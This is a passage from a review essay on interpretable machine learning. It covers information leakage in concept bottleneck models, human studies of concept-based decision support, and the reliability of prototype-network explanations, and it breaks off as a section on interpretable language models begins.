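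- Task leakage occurs when *I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)*, so the predicted concept tells more about the label than the true concept does.
- Leakage between concepts occurs when *I(ĉ₁; ĉ₂) > I(c₁; c₂)*, so two predicted concepts tell more about each other than the true concepts do.

The example with two concepts shows how the first definition works. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, the label is yes in three quarters of cases, and the uncertainty about it is 0.81 bits. Knowing the true value of the first concept removes 0.31 bits, or 38% of the uncertainty. If the predicted score fully determined the label, it would remove 100%. The difference between these shares is 62 percentage points, and the task leakage score is the average of this difference over all the concepts.

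The measure can distinguish between models with similar accuracy. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple three-dimensional scenes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted essentially every concept and label correctly. But when the researchers replaced all the scores with the true concepts, the λ = 0.01 model's accuracy fell 67 percentage points short of what an *f* trained on true concepts achieved, while the λ = 0.1 model had no shortfall. The λ = 0.01 model also had higher leakage scores. Across eight datasets, the correlation between task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

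The measure can miss leakage because it compares totals. If *g* predicts a concept badly, its score loses some legitimate information about the label and may gain the same amount of leaked information, leaving a difference of zero. Makonnen and colleagues avoid this by measuring how much information the predicted concepts add about the label when the true concepts are already known, *I(y; ĉ | c)*. They estimate this by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and the predicted concepts. In artificial data with a known degree of leakage, the estimates mostly moved in the right direction, but a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

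Parisini and colleagues also used their scores to look for the causes of leakage. Leakage increased when λ was low and when a yes/no concept was represented in a form that can hold much more than a yes or no. A third cause was a linear *f* that was too simple for the task. People often choose a linear *f* because it is easy to read, but it cannot represent a rule such as "bone spurs matter only if the joint space is narrow". When the researchers made the label depend on the concepts in ways that a linear *f* could not represent, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons. Keeping *f* simple had moved some of the computation into the part of the model that people cannot read.

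### Telling spheres from cubes by colour and size

Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage follows directly from how concept bottlenecks are defined. Training requires that each concept can be recovered from its own score, but it doesn't limit what other information the score can carry. In principle, a single score with enough decimal places could encode the whole photograph and still meet the requirement.

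To create a real bottleneck, they add a penalty that pushes every score towards a fixed value for its concept. For a yes/no concept, the targets are +3 and −3 on an unbounded scale. If the penalty works, everyone with an irregular income gets about the same score, so differences between their scores can no longer carry information about gambling.

They tested the penalty on tasks from which they had deliberately withheld some relevant information. One used computer-generated scenes, each containing an object of one of four shapes. The task was to identify the shape, but the named concepts covered only the object's colour and size. The table compares accuracy with and without the strictest version of the penalty:

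| Task | Ordinary concept bottleneck | Strictest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of an object in a generated scene | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Ten kinds of object in small photographs | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Bird species | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Kind of animal | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The ordinary model identified every shape from scores that were supposed to represent only colour and size. With the penalty, it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. A user who trusted the concept names would have believed that the ordinary model could tell a sphere from a cube by its colour. The ordinary model's scores also contained information that was useless for the task, removing about a fifth of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation.

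The penalty reduced concept accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so task accuracy fell mainly because the penalty removed leaked information. Almudévar and colleagues say that this loss should not count against their method. A model that fails when its concepts cannot support the task is less misleading than one that succeeds by using leaked information. But a model that is right 30% of the time is too inaccurate to use, and its designer would need better concepts or another kind of model.

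On photographs, the penalty removed much less of the withheld information and lowered accuracy by about two to four points. In the ten-object task, the ordinary model's representation reduced uncertainty about the withheld attributes by 18.5%, and under the strictest penalty it still reduced it by 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues concede that removing the information completely remains difficult for varied images.

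For the photographs, they also simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with true ones. In ordinary concept bottlenecks, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error, as in the loan example. Models with the penalty generally benefited more from corrections. On the animal data, where none of the models had leaked much, the methods performed almost identically.

### The case for some leakage

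*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) rejects the goal of eliminating leakage. The argument starts from incomplete concept sets. A set is complete if, once the concepts are known, the input gives almost no further information about the label (*I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0*). A concept set for recognising reptiles that leaves out "scales" is incomplete, and no model restricted to those concepts can do the task well.

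Parisini and colleagues, who want to reduce leakage, give a medical example of it. A model might recommend cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. During training, the model could learn to encode information about spread in its tumour-grade score. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread too.

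Espinosa Zarlenga contends that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, because experts' annotations are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Foundation models, large networks trained for general use, can now propose and label concepts automatically. But models built on those concepts still tend to be less accurate than black boxes, so these concepts must be incomplete too. On this view, designers must choose between allowing leakage and accepting a model too inaccurate to use.

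The proposed solution is "benign leakage", which keeps the extra information separate from the concepts. Each concept's representation should have one part that an intervention changes and a residual part that it leaves alone. Two conditions must hold:

- Sufficiency: the residual parts contain everything that the input reveals about the label beyond the true concepts.
- Localisation: the part that an intervention changes adds as much information about the label as the true concept would.

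In the loan model, this would mean moving the information about betting payments out of the irregular income score and into a separate, unnamed number. The officer could then correct the score without erasing anything else.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss to training, which penalises the error *f* makes in predicting the label when all the concept scores are replaced with their true values. This trains *f* to use correct concepts well and the residual to supply whatever they lack. Under certain assumptions, minimising the loss provably maximises sufficiency, but there is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localisation to follow because neural networks tend to learn the simplest solution, and using the corrected concepts directly is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

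The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A hybrid model had those 22 concept scores plus 500 unnamed numbers that could carry anything, and it learned with the intervention loss. The comparison was an independently trained model with the 22 concepts alone:

| | Hybrid model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 73.3% | 47.6% |
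| Concept prediction (AUC) | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| Average overlap with an independent model's five largest weights for each species | 4.31 of 5 | 4.45 of 5 |

The last row measures the overlap between two models' most heavily weighted inputs to *f*. Two independent models trained from different random starting points had an overlap of 4.45. The hybrid model's overlap with an independent model was almost as high, even though the hybrid model had 500 other numbers available. Without the intervention loss, the overlap was only 2.01. The hybrid model also benefited more from interventions. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model was with all 22 concepts corrected.

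Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model looks better by the measures researchers normally use, and challenges critics to name a definition of interpretability by which it is worse.

### What the bird experiment leaves out

One suitable definition is simulatability. A person can reproduce every prediction of the independent model, including the wrong ones, from its 22 concept scores and its weights. The hybrid model's 22 concept scores are not enough for this, because its predictions also depend on 500 unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either. This reply fails to distinguish explaining why a bird belongs to its species, which the independent model's concepts may not do, from explaining why the model gave its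 answer, which they do.

The hybrid model's accuracy was 25.7 percentage points higher than the independent model's, so at least 25.7% of all the photographs must be ones that only the hybrid model got right. It probably got those right because of the unnamed numbers, so a list of the bird's named concepts would leave out part of the reason for the prediction.

None of the three measures in the table can detect this. The AUC measures how well the 22 scores predict their concepts and leaves out the other 500 numbers. The overlap counts only the five largest weights. If five concepts each had a weight of 2 and the 500 unnamed numbers each had a weight of 0.1, the concepts would fill the top five places, but their weights would sum to 10, while those on the unnamed numbers would sum to 50. A weight's importance also depends on the size of the number it multiplies, as in the credit score where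 each dollar of income seemed to count for almost nothing. The unnamed numbers have no fixed scale, so small weights on them could still have large effects.

The measures are also proxies for human understanding, and the study had no human participants. Espinosa Zarlenga uses them because earlier critics of leakage did. This is a fair way to show that those critics had not proved their case, but it doesn't show that a person would understand the hybrid model as well as the independent one.

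The comparison may also exaggerate how much accuracy a designer must give up to avoid leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained a label predictor on the true values of 22 bird concepts, chosen by the same research group's method, and it identified 83.6% of the birds. If the concepts in the two experiments were similarly informative, missing concepts cannot be the only reason the independent model reached only 47.6%. Some of its errors probably came from mistakes in the predicted concepts, which *f* had never encountered in training. Others probably came from using a linear *f*, since Parisini and colleagues used a more flexible one. Almudévar and colleagues' bird model reached 73.5% under the strictest penalty, although it had more concepts and still leaked a little.

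Parisini and colleagues recommend checking whether the concepts are complete before building a concept-based model. A designer can train several label predictors on the true concepts, starting with a linear one. If even the most complex predictor is inaccurate, the concepts are probably incomplete. If no further concepts are available, they conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga would use a leaky model in that situation, arguing that a partial explanation is still useful and that experts often explain their own reasoning only in part.

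Which of them is right depends on what the user needs. A birdwatcher who wants the species and a few visible reasons loses little if the model also used information that the concepts don't name. A doctor deciding whether to overrule a treatment recommendation needs to know whether that unnamed information includes anything important, and can't learn this from the concepts.

### Correcting some concepts but not others

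The intervention loss improves predictions when all the concepts have been corrected, but a person using a model with 50 concepts might correct only three. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when only some of the concepts are corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a revision of the earlier argument.

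They prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting the two conditions for benign leakage while correct interventions still make its predictions arbitrarily worse. This is possible because the conditions restrict what information the representation contains, but not how *f* responds when someone changes part of it. Suppose one of the unnamed numbers is high whenever *g* gets a concept wrong. During training, *f* could learn to reverse the concept in those cases. If a user then corrects the concept, the unnamed number stays high, and *f* reverses the correction.

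To see how common such harm is, they built 80 different sets of 50 concepts from the bird data and trained three hybrid models on each. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average error on the label, measured by the task loss, ever rose above its level before the first correction.

| Training | Change in loss after all corrections | Largest average rise along the way | Harmful orders |
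|---|---|---|---|
| With the intervention loss | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| With the intervention loss and a monotonic loss | not compared here | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

In models trained without the intervention loss or the monotonic loss, correcting all the concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the intervention loss, correcting them all lowered it slightly, but predictions still got worse at some point in 91.2% of the correction orders. Verghese and colleagues introduce the monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that increases the error. Adding it reduced the number of harmful orders and the size of the harm, and accuracy stayed at about 78% in all three kinds of model.

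The 91.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts every increase, however small, and most were tiny. But the loss is averaged over many photographs, so a correction that slightly improves the predictions for most birds could make those for a few much worse without this showing in the average. The concepts were also corrected in random order, whereas a person would probably start with those that looked most clearly wrong, so we can't tell from the experiment how often real users would make a prediction worse.

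The harm tended to be greater when the named concepts left more of the label unexplained. Verghese and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with five named concepts, where they checked every possible order of correction. A user's corrections are therefore least dependable in the models that rely most on leakage for their accuracy.

### When the data change

Leakage may cause more trouble when a model is used on data unlike its training examples. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges this risk, citing 2025 work with colleagues that found leakage can severely reduce the benefit of interventions on such data. Leaked information may also give *f* access to shortcuts, such as a background that happened to appear with one species in the training photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga considers these concerns legitimate but points out that shortcuts affect neural networks in general.

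However, concept bottlenecks are supposed to offer a protection that other networks lack. Suppose a camera adds a tint that confuses *g*. If an expert sets every concept correctly in a strict bottleneck, the prediction no longer depends on the photograph, so the tint cannot affect it. In a hybrid model, the 500 unnamed numbers still come from the tinted photograph, and the expert cannot correct them.

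## Do concept bottlenecks help people make better decisions?

Researchers who study leakage usually test corrections by having a program replace the predicted concepts with the true ones. A real user must notice that a concept is wrong, make the effort to correct it, and decide whether to believe the new prediction. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested concept bottlenecks with 705 people in two experiments. The model's help made people more accurate, but they gained little from seeing its concepts as well as its prediction.

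### Phishing emails and sparrows

In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or phishing (fraudulent messages that try to steal information or install harmful software). In the other, 342 people judged whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person judged ten items, eight that the model classified correctly and two that it got wrong. The most accurate people earned a £5 bonus.

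Each model used six concepts, three pointing to each answer. The email concepts included time pressure and a request to reply, and the bird concepts included a striped chest and a white throat. People received one of four levels of help, and their average accuracy was:

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
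| Prediction and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

With emails, every kind of help significantly improved accuracy, but the three groups with help did not differ significantly from one another. With sparrows, people who saw the concepts as well as the prediction did significantly better than people without help, while people who saw only the prediction did not. However, these two groups with help did not differ significantly from each other, so the result does not establish that adding the concepts helped. The model alone was correct on 80% of the items, so people working with it did only slightly better than if they had copied its answers.

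The sparrow experiment may understate the value of help. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the group without help, so the people who remained in that group may have been unusually careful.

### When the model was wrong

On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.047). This is the best evidence from either experiment that concepts help people catch errors. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, visible coefficients made people worse at correcting a bad price. However, people without any help did about as well on these emails as those who saw fixed concepts, so the concepts may only have undone the harm of a wrong prediction. People who could change the concepts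 did not do significantly better than the prediction-only group.

No group did significantly better than another on misclassified sparrows. People without help tended to do best, which suggests that the wrong predictions misled some of the others.

### The people who never clicked

About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with sparrows). The others mostly used the feature as its designers intended. Across the whole interactive group, people changed 33% of the wrong sparrow concepts and 5% of the right ones, compared with 22% and 9% for emails.

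Excluding the 30 people who never clicked from the sparrow results raises the interactive group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the prediction-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues rely mainly on this comparison to conclude that an interactive concept bottleneck can help people more than a model that shows only its predictions.

But the groups being compared are no longer similar. The prediction-only group presumably also included people who wouldn't have bothered to click, and nobody could identify and exclude them. If two thirds of each group are careful people who score 86% and the rest score 77%, whatever help they get, each group averages 83%. Removing the less careful third from one group would raise its average to 86% even if clicking had no effect.

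Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may explain part of the gain, but they doubt that it explains all of it, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement with emails. Their supplementary tables weaken this argument. With sparrows, the exclusion raised the interactive group's odds of a right answer from 1.98 to 2.69 times those of people without help. With emails, it raised them from 1.65 to 2.04 times, a smaller but not negligible rise.

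Comparing each person's answers across different birds gives stronger evidence. Among people who changed a concept at least once, the odds of a right answer were 2.9 times as high for the birds on which they did so, after adjusting for differences between people and between photographs. Motivation alone doesn't easily explain this, but people chose when to change a concept and may have done so when the bird's markings were easiest to see. With emails, changing a concept made no significant difference.

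Even if clicking to check the concepts helped, it may mainly have stopped people from rejecting correct predictions rather than helped them catch errors. The people who clicked did significantly better than the prediction-only group on sparrows the model had classified correctly (p = 0.031), but not on those it had misclassified.

### What a click could change

Clicking seemed to help with sparrows but not with emails, and Bogani and colleagues suggest this is because concept bottlenecks work best when people find the task hard and the concepts easy to identify. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts by hand, and at first they agreed on 90% of the labels for birds but only 74% for emails.

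Another possible reason is that even perfect corrections could barely improve the email model's accuracy. According to the supplementary tables, the complete model classified 92.3% of test emails correctly, and its label predictor classified 93% correctly when given the true concepts. For sparrows, the true concepts raised accuracy from 81.4% to 100%. The two experiments also differed in how familiar the task was and how clear the concepts were, so they can't show which difference mattered.

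The display also hid part of the calculation. People saw a blue box for each concept the model had detected and a grey box for each one it had not, but the model made its prediction from graded scores between −1 and 1. Clicking a box moved the score to the opposite extreme, and clicking again restored the original score. If the model had weakly detected a white throat, with a score of 0.2, someone who could see the white throat clearly could not raise the score to 1. The same pattern of boxes could lead to different predictions, as people were told in the instructions, so nobody could reliably work out the prediction from the boxes.

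A concept's name can mislead people even without leakage. Bogani and colleagues renamed some bird concepts to make them easier to understand, but two of the new names were misleading. They used "crested head" for a score trained on labels for a brown crown, and "warm-coloured eyebrow" for one trained on labels for a buff nape (the back of the neck). A participant who saw no crest and switched that box off was in effect telling the model that the bird's crown was not brown.

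Mistakes in the concepts may also affect whether people believe the prediction. In an exploratory analysis of sparrow photographs that the model had classified correctly, concept errors were more likely to lead participants to reject the right answer when participants could not change the concepts than when they could (p = 0.042). The effect was small, and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts.

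### Skin lesions and blackjack

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington et al., 2025) tested concept bottlenecks with both experts and lay people. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each classified ten photographs as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified 70% of the photographs correctly. The clinicians could move a slider for each concept and watch the prediction update.

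On average, the clinicians were right 78.3% of the time. The seven who moved any sliders scored 78.6% and the five who didn't scored 78.0%, so the sliders made no visible difference to accuracy. Clinicians agreed with the model less often when they used the sliders, choosing its initial answer for 66% of those photographs, compared with 82% of the photographs on which they left the sliders alone (p = 0.03).

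Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that the sliders helped clinicians trust the model about as much as they should, since 66% is close to the model's 70% accuracy. But a clinician could agree with 70% of a model's answers and still agree with the wrong ones. The clinicians may also have used the sliders because they already disagreed with the model.

The other experiment had 104 lay participants, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack while a model suggested moves. The model suggested the best move 98.9% of the time for half of them and 81.3% of the time for the other half. The concepts described the cards, such as whether the dealer's cards were worth ten. Some participants saw only the suggested move, some also saw the concepts, and some could change the concepts too.

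With the better model, people who saw fixed concepts as well as the model's suggestions chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only the suggestions. With the worse model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The improvement across both models was significant (p = 0.042). People who saw the concepts also agreed with the model more often.

Changing the concepts did not clearly add to this. Only 23 of the 52 people who could change them did. They agreed with the model more often when they changed something, but they did not play significantly better than those who left the concepts alone (p = 0.195). Furby and colleagues warn that interaction may make lay people trust a model too much.

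### Corrected concepts, unimproved answers

In both experiments, people's changes mostly made the concepts more accurate, but the model's own answers generally stayed about as accurate as before or got worse. Only the weaker blackjack model's answers tended to improve. Just 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes and 29 of the blackjack players' 243 changes altered the model's answer.

Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models rely on different concepts. A dermatologist may carefully correct a feature that matters to dermatologists but has almost no weight in the model. Another possible explanation is that the final settings did not always reflect what people believed, because nearly half of the clinicians' changes and about two thirds of the players' changes looked like experiments with the sliders.

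A partial correction can also produce a combination of concepts that never appeared in training. Verghese and colleagues note that this can happen even when the concepts contain everything relevant to the task. For example, a blackjack player might switch on the concept for a dealer's hand worth ten without switching off the one for nine. Leakage could also spoil corrections, but Furby and colleagues did not measure it, so their results can't separate these causes.

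The experiments were also too small to support firm conclusions. In a critique of the earlier work, Bogani and colleagues note that each blackjack group had only 13 people and that no group played every game without a model. Participants played only their first game unaided, so practice could explain any later improvement. The dermatology experiment had no unaided group and no group that saw only predictions or fixed concepts, so it can't show whether the concepts, the sliders or the model helped the clinicians.

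Other medical studies are more encouraging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found six studies of concept-based explanations, with promising results. In the largest, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75% of cases. In another, seven radiologists used interactive concepts to read prostate scans, with positive results for understanding, trust and the accuracy of their scores. In two other studies, radiologists got little from post-hoc explanations that highlighted parts of the scan. But the three studies of radiologists had seven to ten participants each, and their designs differed. Clinicians can also find an explanation useful without making better decisions.

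### How many concepts people will read

Koh and colleagues' bird model has 112 concepts, far more than the six on the sparrow screen. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people cope with longer lists. In the study, 125 online workers looked at photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Some were given a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as a bed or a coffee table, and ticked the ones they saw in the photograph. The interface then added up the weights of the ticked concepts to score each of four possible scenes. Others saw ten example photographs of each scene instead of concepts.

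| Explanation | Share of present concepts that people ticked | Typical time per photograph | Match with the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | none shown | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which the true concepts would have led to the model's answer. Even with eight everyday objects to look for, the concepts participants ticked led to a different answer more than a third of the time. Longer lists took much more time and did not produce better matches. After seeing how often each explanation was correct, participants could choose a length, and 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts while only 6% chose 64.

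The explanations in this experiment were post hoc, because they came from a linear model of the concepts that imitated a black box. They had the same form as a concept bottleneck with a linear label predictor, so the results should apply to reading such a model. But people had to judge every concept from scratch, whereas a user of a concept bottleneck can look just for scores that seem wrong, so the experiment probably overstates how much work it takes to correct a few concepts.

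### When the person correcting the model makes mistakes

People who miss a third of the objects in a bedroom will also make mistakes when they correct a model, and they may be unsure of their corrections. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) simulated uncertain corrections to models that read chest x-rays and handwritten digits. Even a little uncertainty made corrections much less useful if the models had learned only from definite labels. Training on uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty in those labels did harm.

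Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark that shows how good a person's corrections must be before a concept bottleneck is worth using. The task is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, "Glorps" and "Drents", by features such as the shape of their feet and whether they have knees. The researchers wrote the rule that links the features to the types, so they know which concepts matter. An ordinary black-box network was right 88% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of a concept bottleneck that had all the relevant concepts:

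| Source of corrections | No corrections | Up to one per robot | Up to three | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| A simulated expert, right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| A language model, right about 80% of the time | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The concept bottleneck clearly beat the black box when the corrections were perfect, but with the simulated expert it was at best about as good, and further corrections made it worse. The first correction goes to the concept most likely to change the prediction, where the expert's answer is often useful. Later corrections probably overwrite many scores that were already right.

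The language model was about as accurate as the simulated expert but helped far less, because it could only guess whether a robot had knees. The concept bottleneck was also guessing about knees, so that concept most needed correcting. Average accuracy would likewise be a poor measure of a real expert's usefulness if the expert struggled with the same concepts as the bottleneck.

Expert corrections could not make up for missing concepts. In another version of the benchmark, the concepts covered only the six types of foot in the training pictures, but four more types appeared later. Even after perfect corrections, the concept bottleneck correctly classified only 77% of robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92% of the others. Its overall accuracy was 85.7%, lower than the black box's.

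Skirzyński and colleagues also found that a sensible-looking restriction can remove most of the benefit of corrections. A designer might forbid the model to count knees as evidence against one of the types, because both types can have knees. The restriction raised accuracy before corrections, since the model stopped relying on a concept it couldn't detect. A designer who checked only the uncorrected model would therefore think the restriction had helped. But correcting every concept then added only one or two percentage points of accuracy, compared with about eight without the restriction.

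These figures measure the model's answer after corrections, but a real expert could still overrule that answer. The benchmark therefore shows when corrections could help, but it doesn't show what people would decide.

### Leakage has not been tested on users

In the robot benchmark, leakage did the most harm when another AI model, instead of a person, had labelled the concepts for training. Setting all of these concepts to their true values lowered the concept bottleneck's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's concept scores to yes or no. Rounding didn't change which concepts the model marked as present or absent, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The label predictor had been relying on information in the exact scores, which any correction would erase.

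Nobody knows how real users would cope with a model like this. Bogani and colleagues gave 705 people models that allowed little leakage, because the models used independent training, with a separate yes-or-no detector for each of the six concepts. Only the graded scores could carry a little extra information.

Research on leakage relies on simulated corrections. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a training penalty that reduces leakage, and reports that accuracy then rises steadily as a program corrects more groups of concepts. Verghese and colleagues, who also had no human participants, found that partial corrections often made predictions worse. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model can respond well to corrections and still leak.

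No published experiment appears to combine these two lines of research. The skin and blackjack experiments come closest, because real people changed graded scores in models that may have leaked, but the researchers didn't measure or vary the leakage. A direct test would give similar groups of people two equally accurate models with the same named concepts, only one of which leaks. It could show whether people notice when a true correction makes the prediction worse, and whether they blame the model or doubt what they saw. It should also follow people who never correct anything, because even though they make no corrections for leakage to affect, they may still mistake the named concepts for the model's full reasons.

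## Are prototype networks and language models built for interpretability any clearer?

People have to name and label a concept bottleneck's concepts before training it. A prototype network avoids this by explaining its classification of an image with similar pieces of training photographs. Researchers have also built language models whose internal components are designed to be understandable. User studies suggest that prototype explanations are a poor guide to whether a prediction is right, and few researchers have run such studies on the language models.

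### "This looks like that"

*This Looks Like That* (2018), which Rudin co-wrote, introduced the best-known prototype network, ProtoPNet. On the photographs of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues also used, it learns ten prototypes per species. Each prototype corresponds to a patch of a training photograph, such as a head or a striped wing. The network classifies a new photograph in four steps:

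1. A deep neural network turns the photograph into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each region.
2. For every region and every prototype, the program measures the distance *d* between their vectors and converts it into a similarity score, *log((d + 1) / (d + ε))*, where *ε* is a tiny constant.
3. It keeps each prototype's highest score anywhere in the photograph.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

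When *ε* is 0.0001, a distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4 and a distance of 1 gives 0.7. The user sees the matching region beside the prototype, which suggests that the two look alike.

ProtoPNet's developers mainly argue that its prototypes take part in the computation, unlike pictures chosen afterwards to illustrate a black box. They also found that the patches closest to a prototype generally share a meaning. For one prototype, the patches were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another, they were all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. ProtoPNet was somewhat less accurate than the best black-box models, but its developers thought more training might narrow the gap.

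However, a person can follow only the last two steps. The distances are measured between vectors produced by a network that people can't interpret, so two patches can be close for reasons nobody can see in the pictures. As with attention weights, the numbers are accurate but easy to misread.

### When the match is not what it looks like

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that the display is trustworthy only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They found pairs that the network rated as similar but a person would not, and the reverse.

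In one experiment, researchers altered photographs too slightly for people to notice. A prototype of a bird's head had matched the head in the original photograph, but in the altered version it matched the bird's stomach even more strongly. The network still classified all the altered photographs correctly, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

In the other experiment, which involved a more ordinary fault, Hoffmann and colleagues trained networks on photographs that were heavily compressed JPEGs for half the species. Compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photograph looked almost identical, but the networks gave the uncompressed versions much lower similarity scores. They had learned to use compression marks as evidence of the species, while the display showed only one piece of bird beside another.

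Prototype networks could produce misleading matches whenever their training images come from different sources. Suppose a hospital gets most of its cancer scans from a clinic whose software compresses files. The network might then show a doctor two similar shadows as a match, even though the match depends partly on the compression. Most people would notice a head matched to a stomach, but a misleading match in a medical scan is much harder to spot.

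Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and accept that prototype networks usually give understandable explanations. They also found that training on altered images makes the matches more robust but somewhat reduces accuracy.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025) show in *Birds look like cars* that the displayed reasoning can also be made misleading on purpose. One of their networks identified bird species with 85.7% accuracy while comparing the birds to parts of cars, compared with 87.2% for the original network. They also manipulated medical image classifiers so that the explanation concealed what had changed the prediction. They warn that confirmation bias can hide such problems, because people who expect two patches to look alike tend to find a resemblance, such as a shared colour.

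These manipulations show that a prototype network can be accurate even if its prototypes make no sense to people, so high accuracy is not evidence that the explanations are meaningful. They don't show that an untouched network is misleading, because they required full access to the networks. Baniecki and Biecek think concept bottlenecks are harder to manipulate in these ways, partly because a user can compare a named concept with the image.

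### Could people tell right from wrong?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation in 19 studies with 50 online participants each. GradCAM is a post-hoc method that highlights the image regions most important to an ordinary network's prediction. The other three come from networks designed to be interpretable. These include BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions and shows it as a heat map, and ProtoTree, a decision tree that branches on whether a prototype is present in the image.

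In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible predictions and chose the correct one. The researchers used bird photographs and hid the species names, so that people would have to rely on the explanations. The results were:

| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct choice out of four |
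|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions whichever explanation they saw. ProtoPNet helped a little. With it, people accepted correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 5 points with GradCAM. But GradCAM did best on the distinction task, so the studies don't show a general advantage for interpretable design.

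The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the model was wrong, people chose the correct species 26% of the time with GradCAM and 32% with BagNet. The researchers did not run this version with the prototype networks.

People also struggled to work out what a model had predicted. BagNet always predicts the species whose heat map shows the most evidence, so participants only had to pick the strongest of four maps. They picked it 50% of the time when the model's prediction was right and 30% when it was wrong.

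Participants had more trouble with ProtoTree's similarity scores than with its tree structure. They correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree, but their ratings of how similar the prototypes were to the image had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's own scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, too, the researchers found no significant relation between people's ratings and the network's scores.

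Participants saw simplified versions of the models. ProtoTree has 511 tests, with up to ten on a path. This overwhelmed people in a pilot study, so participants made only the last two decisions. For ProtoPNet, the researchers left out the similarity scores and weights. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that hiding the scores and grouping the prototypes by species misrepresents how such models work, and that detailed ratings of vague qualities like similarity are unreliable.

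These objections weaken the findings about similarity more than the findings about errors. With the scores and weights, people could have calculated ProtoPNet's prediction, but that wouldn't have told them whether it was correct. The participants were also not bird experts, which is a more serious limitation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal test would use experts or real users.

Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

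### Language models with readable parts

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, by giving every possible next token a score. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* describes five ways to build one with readable parts:

| Approach | What people can inspect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
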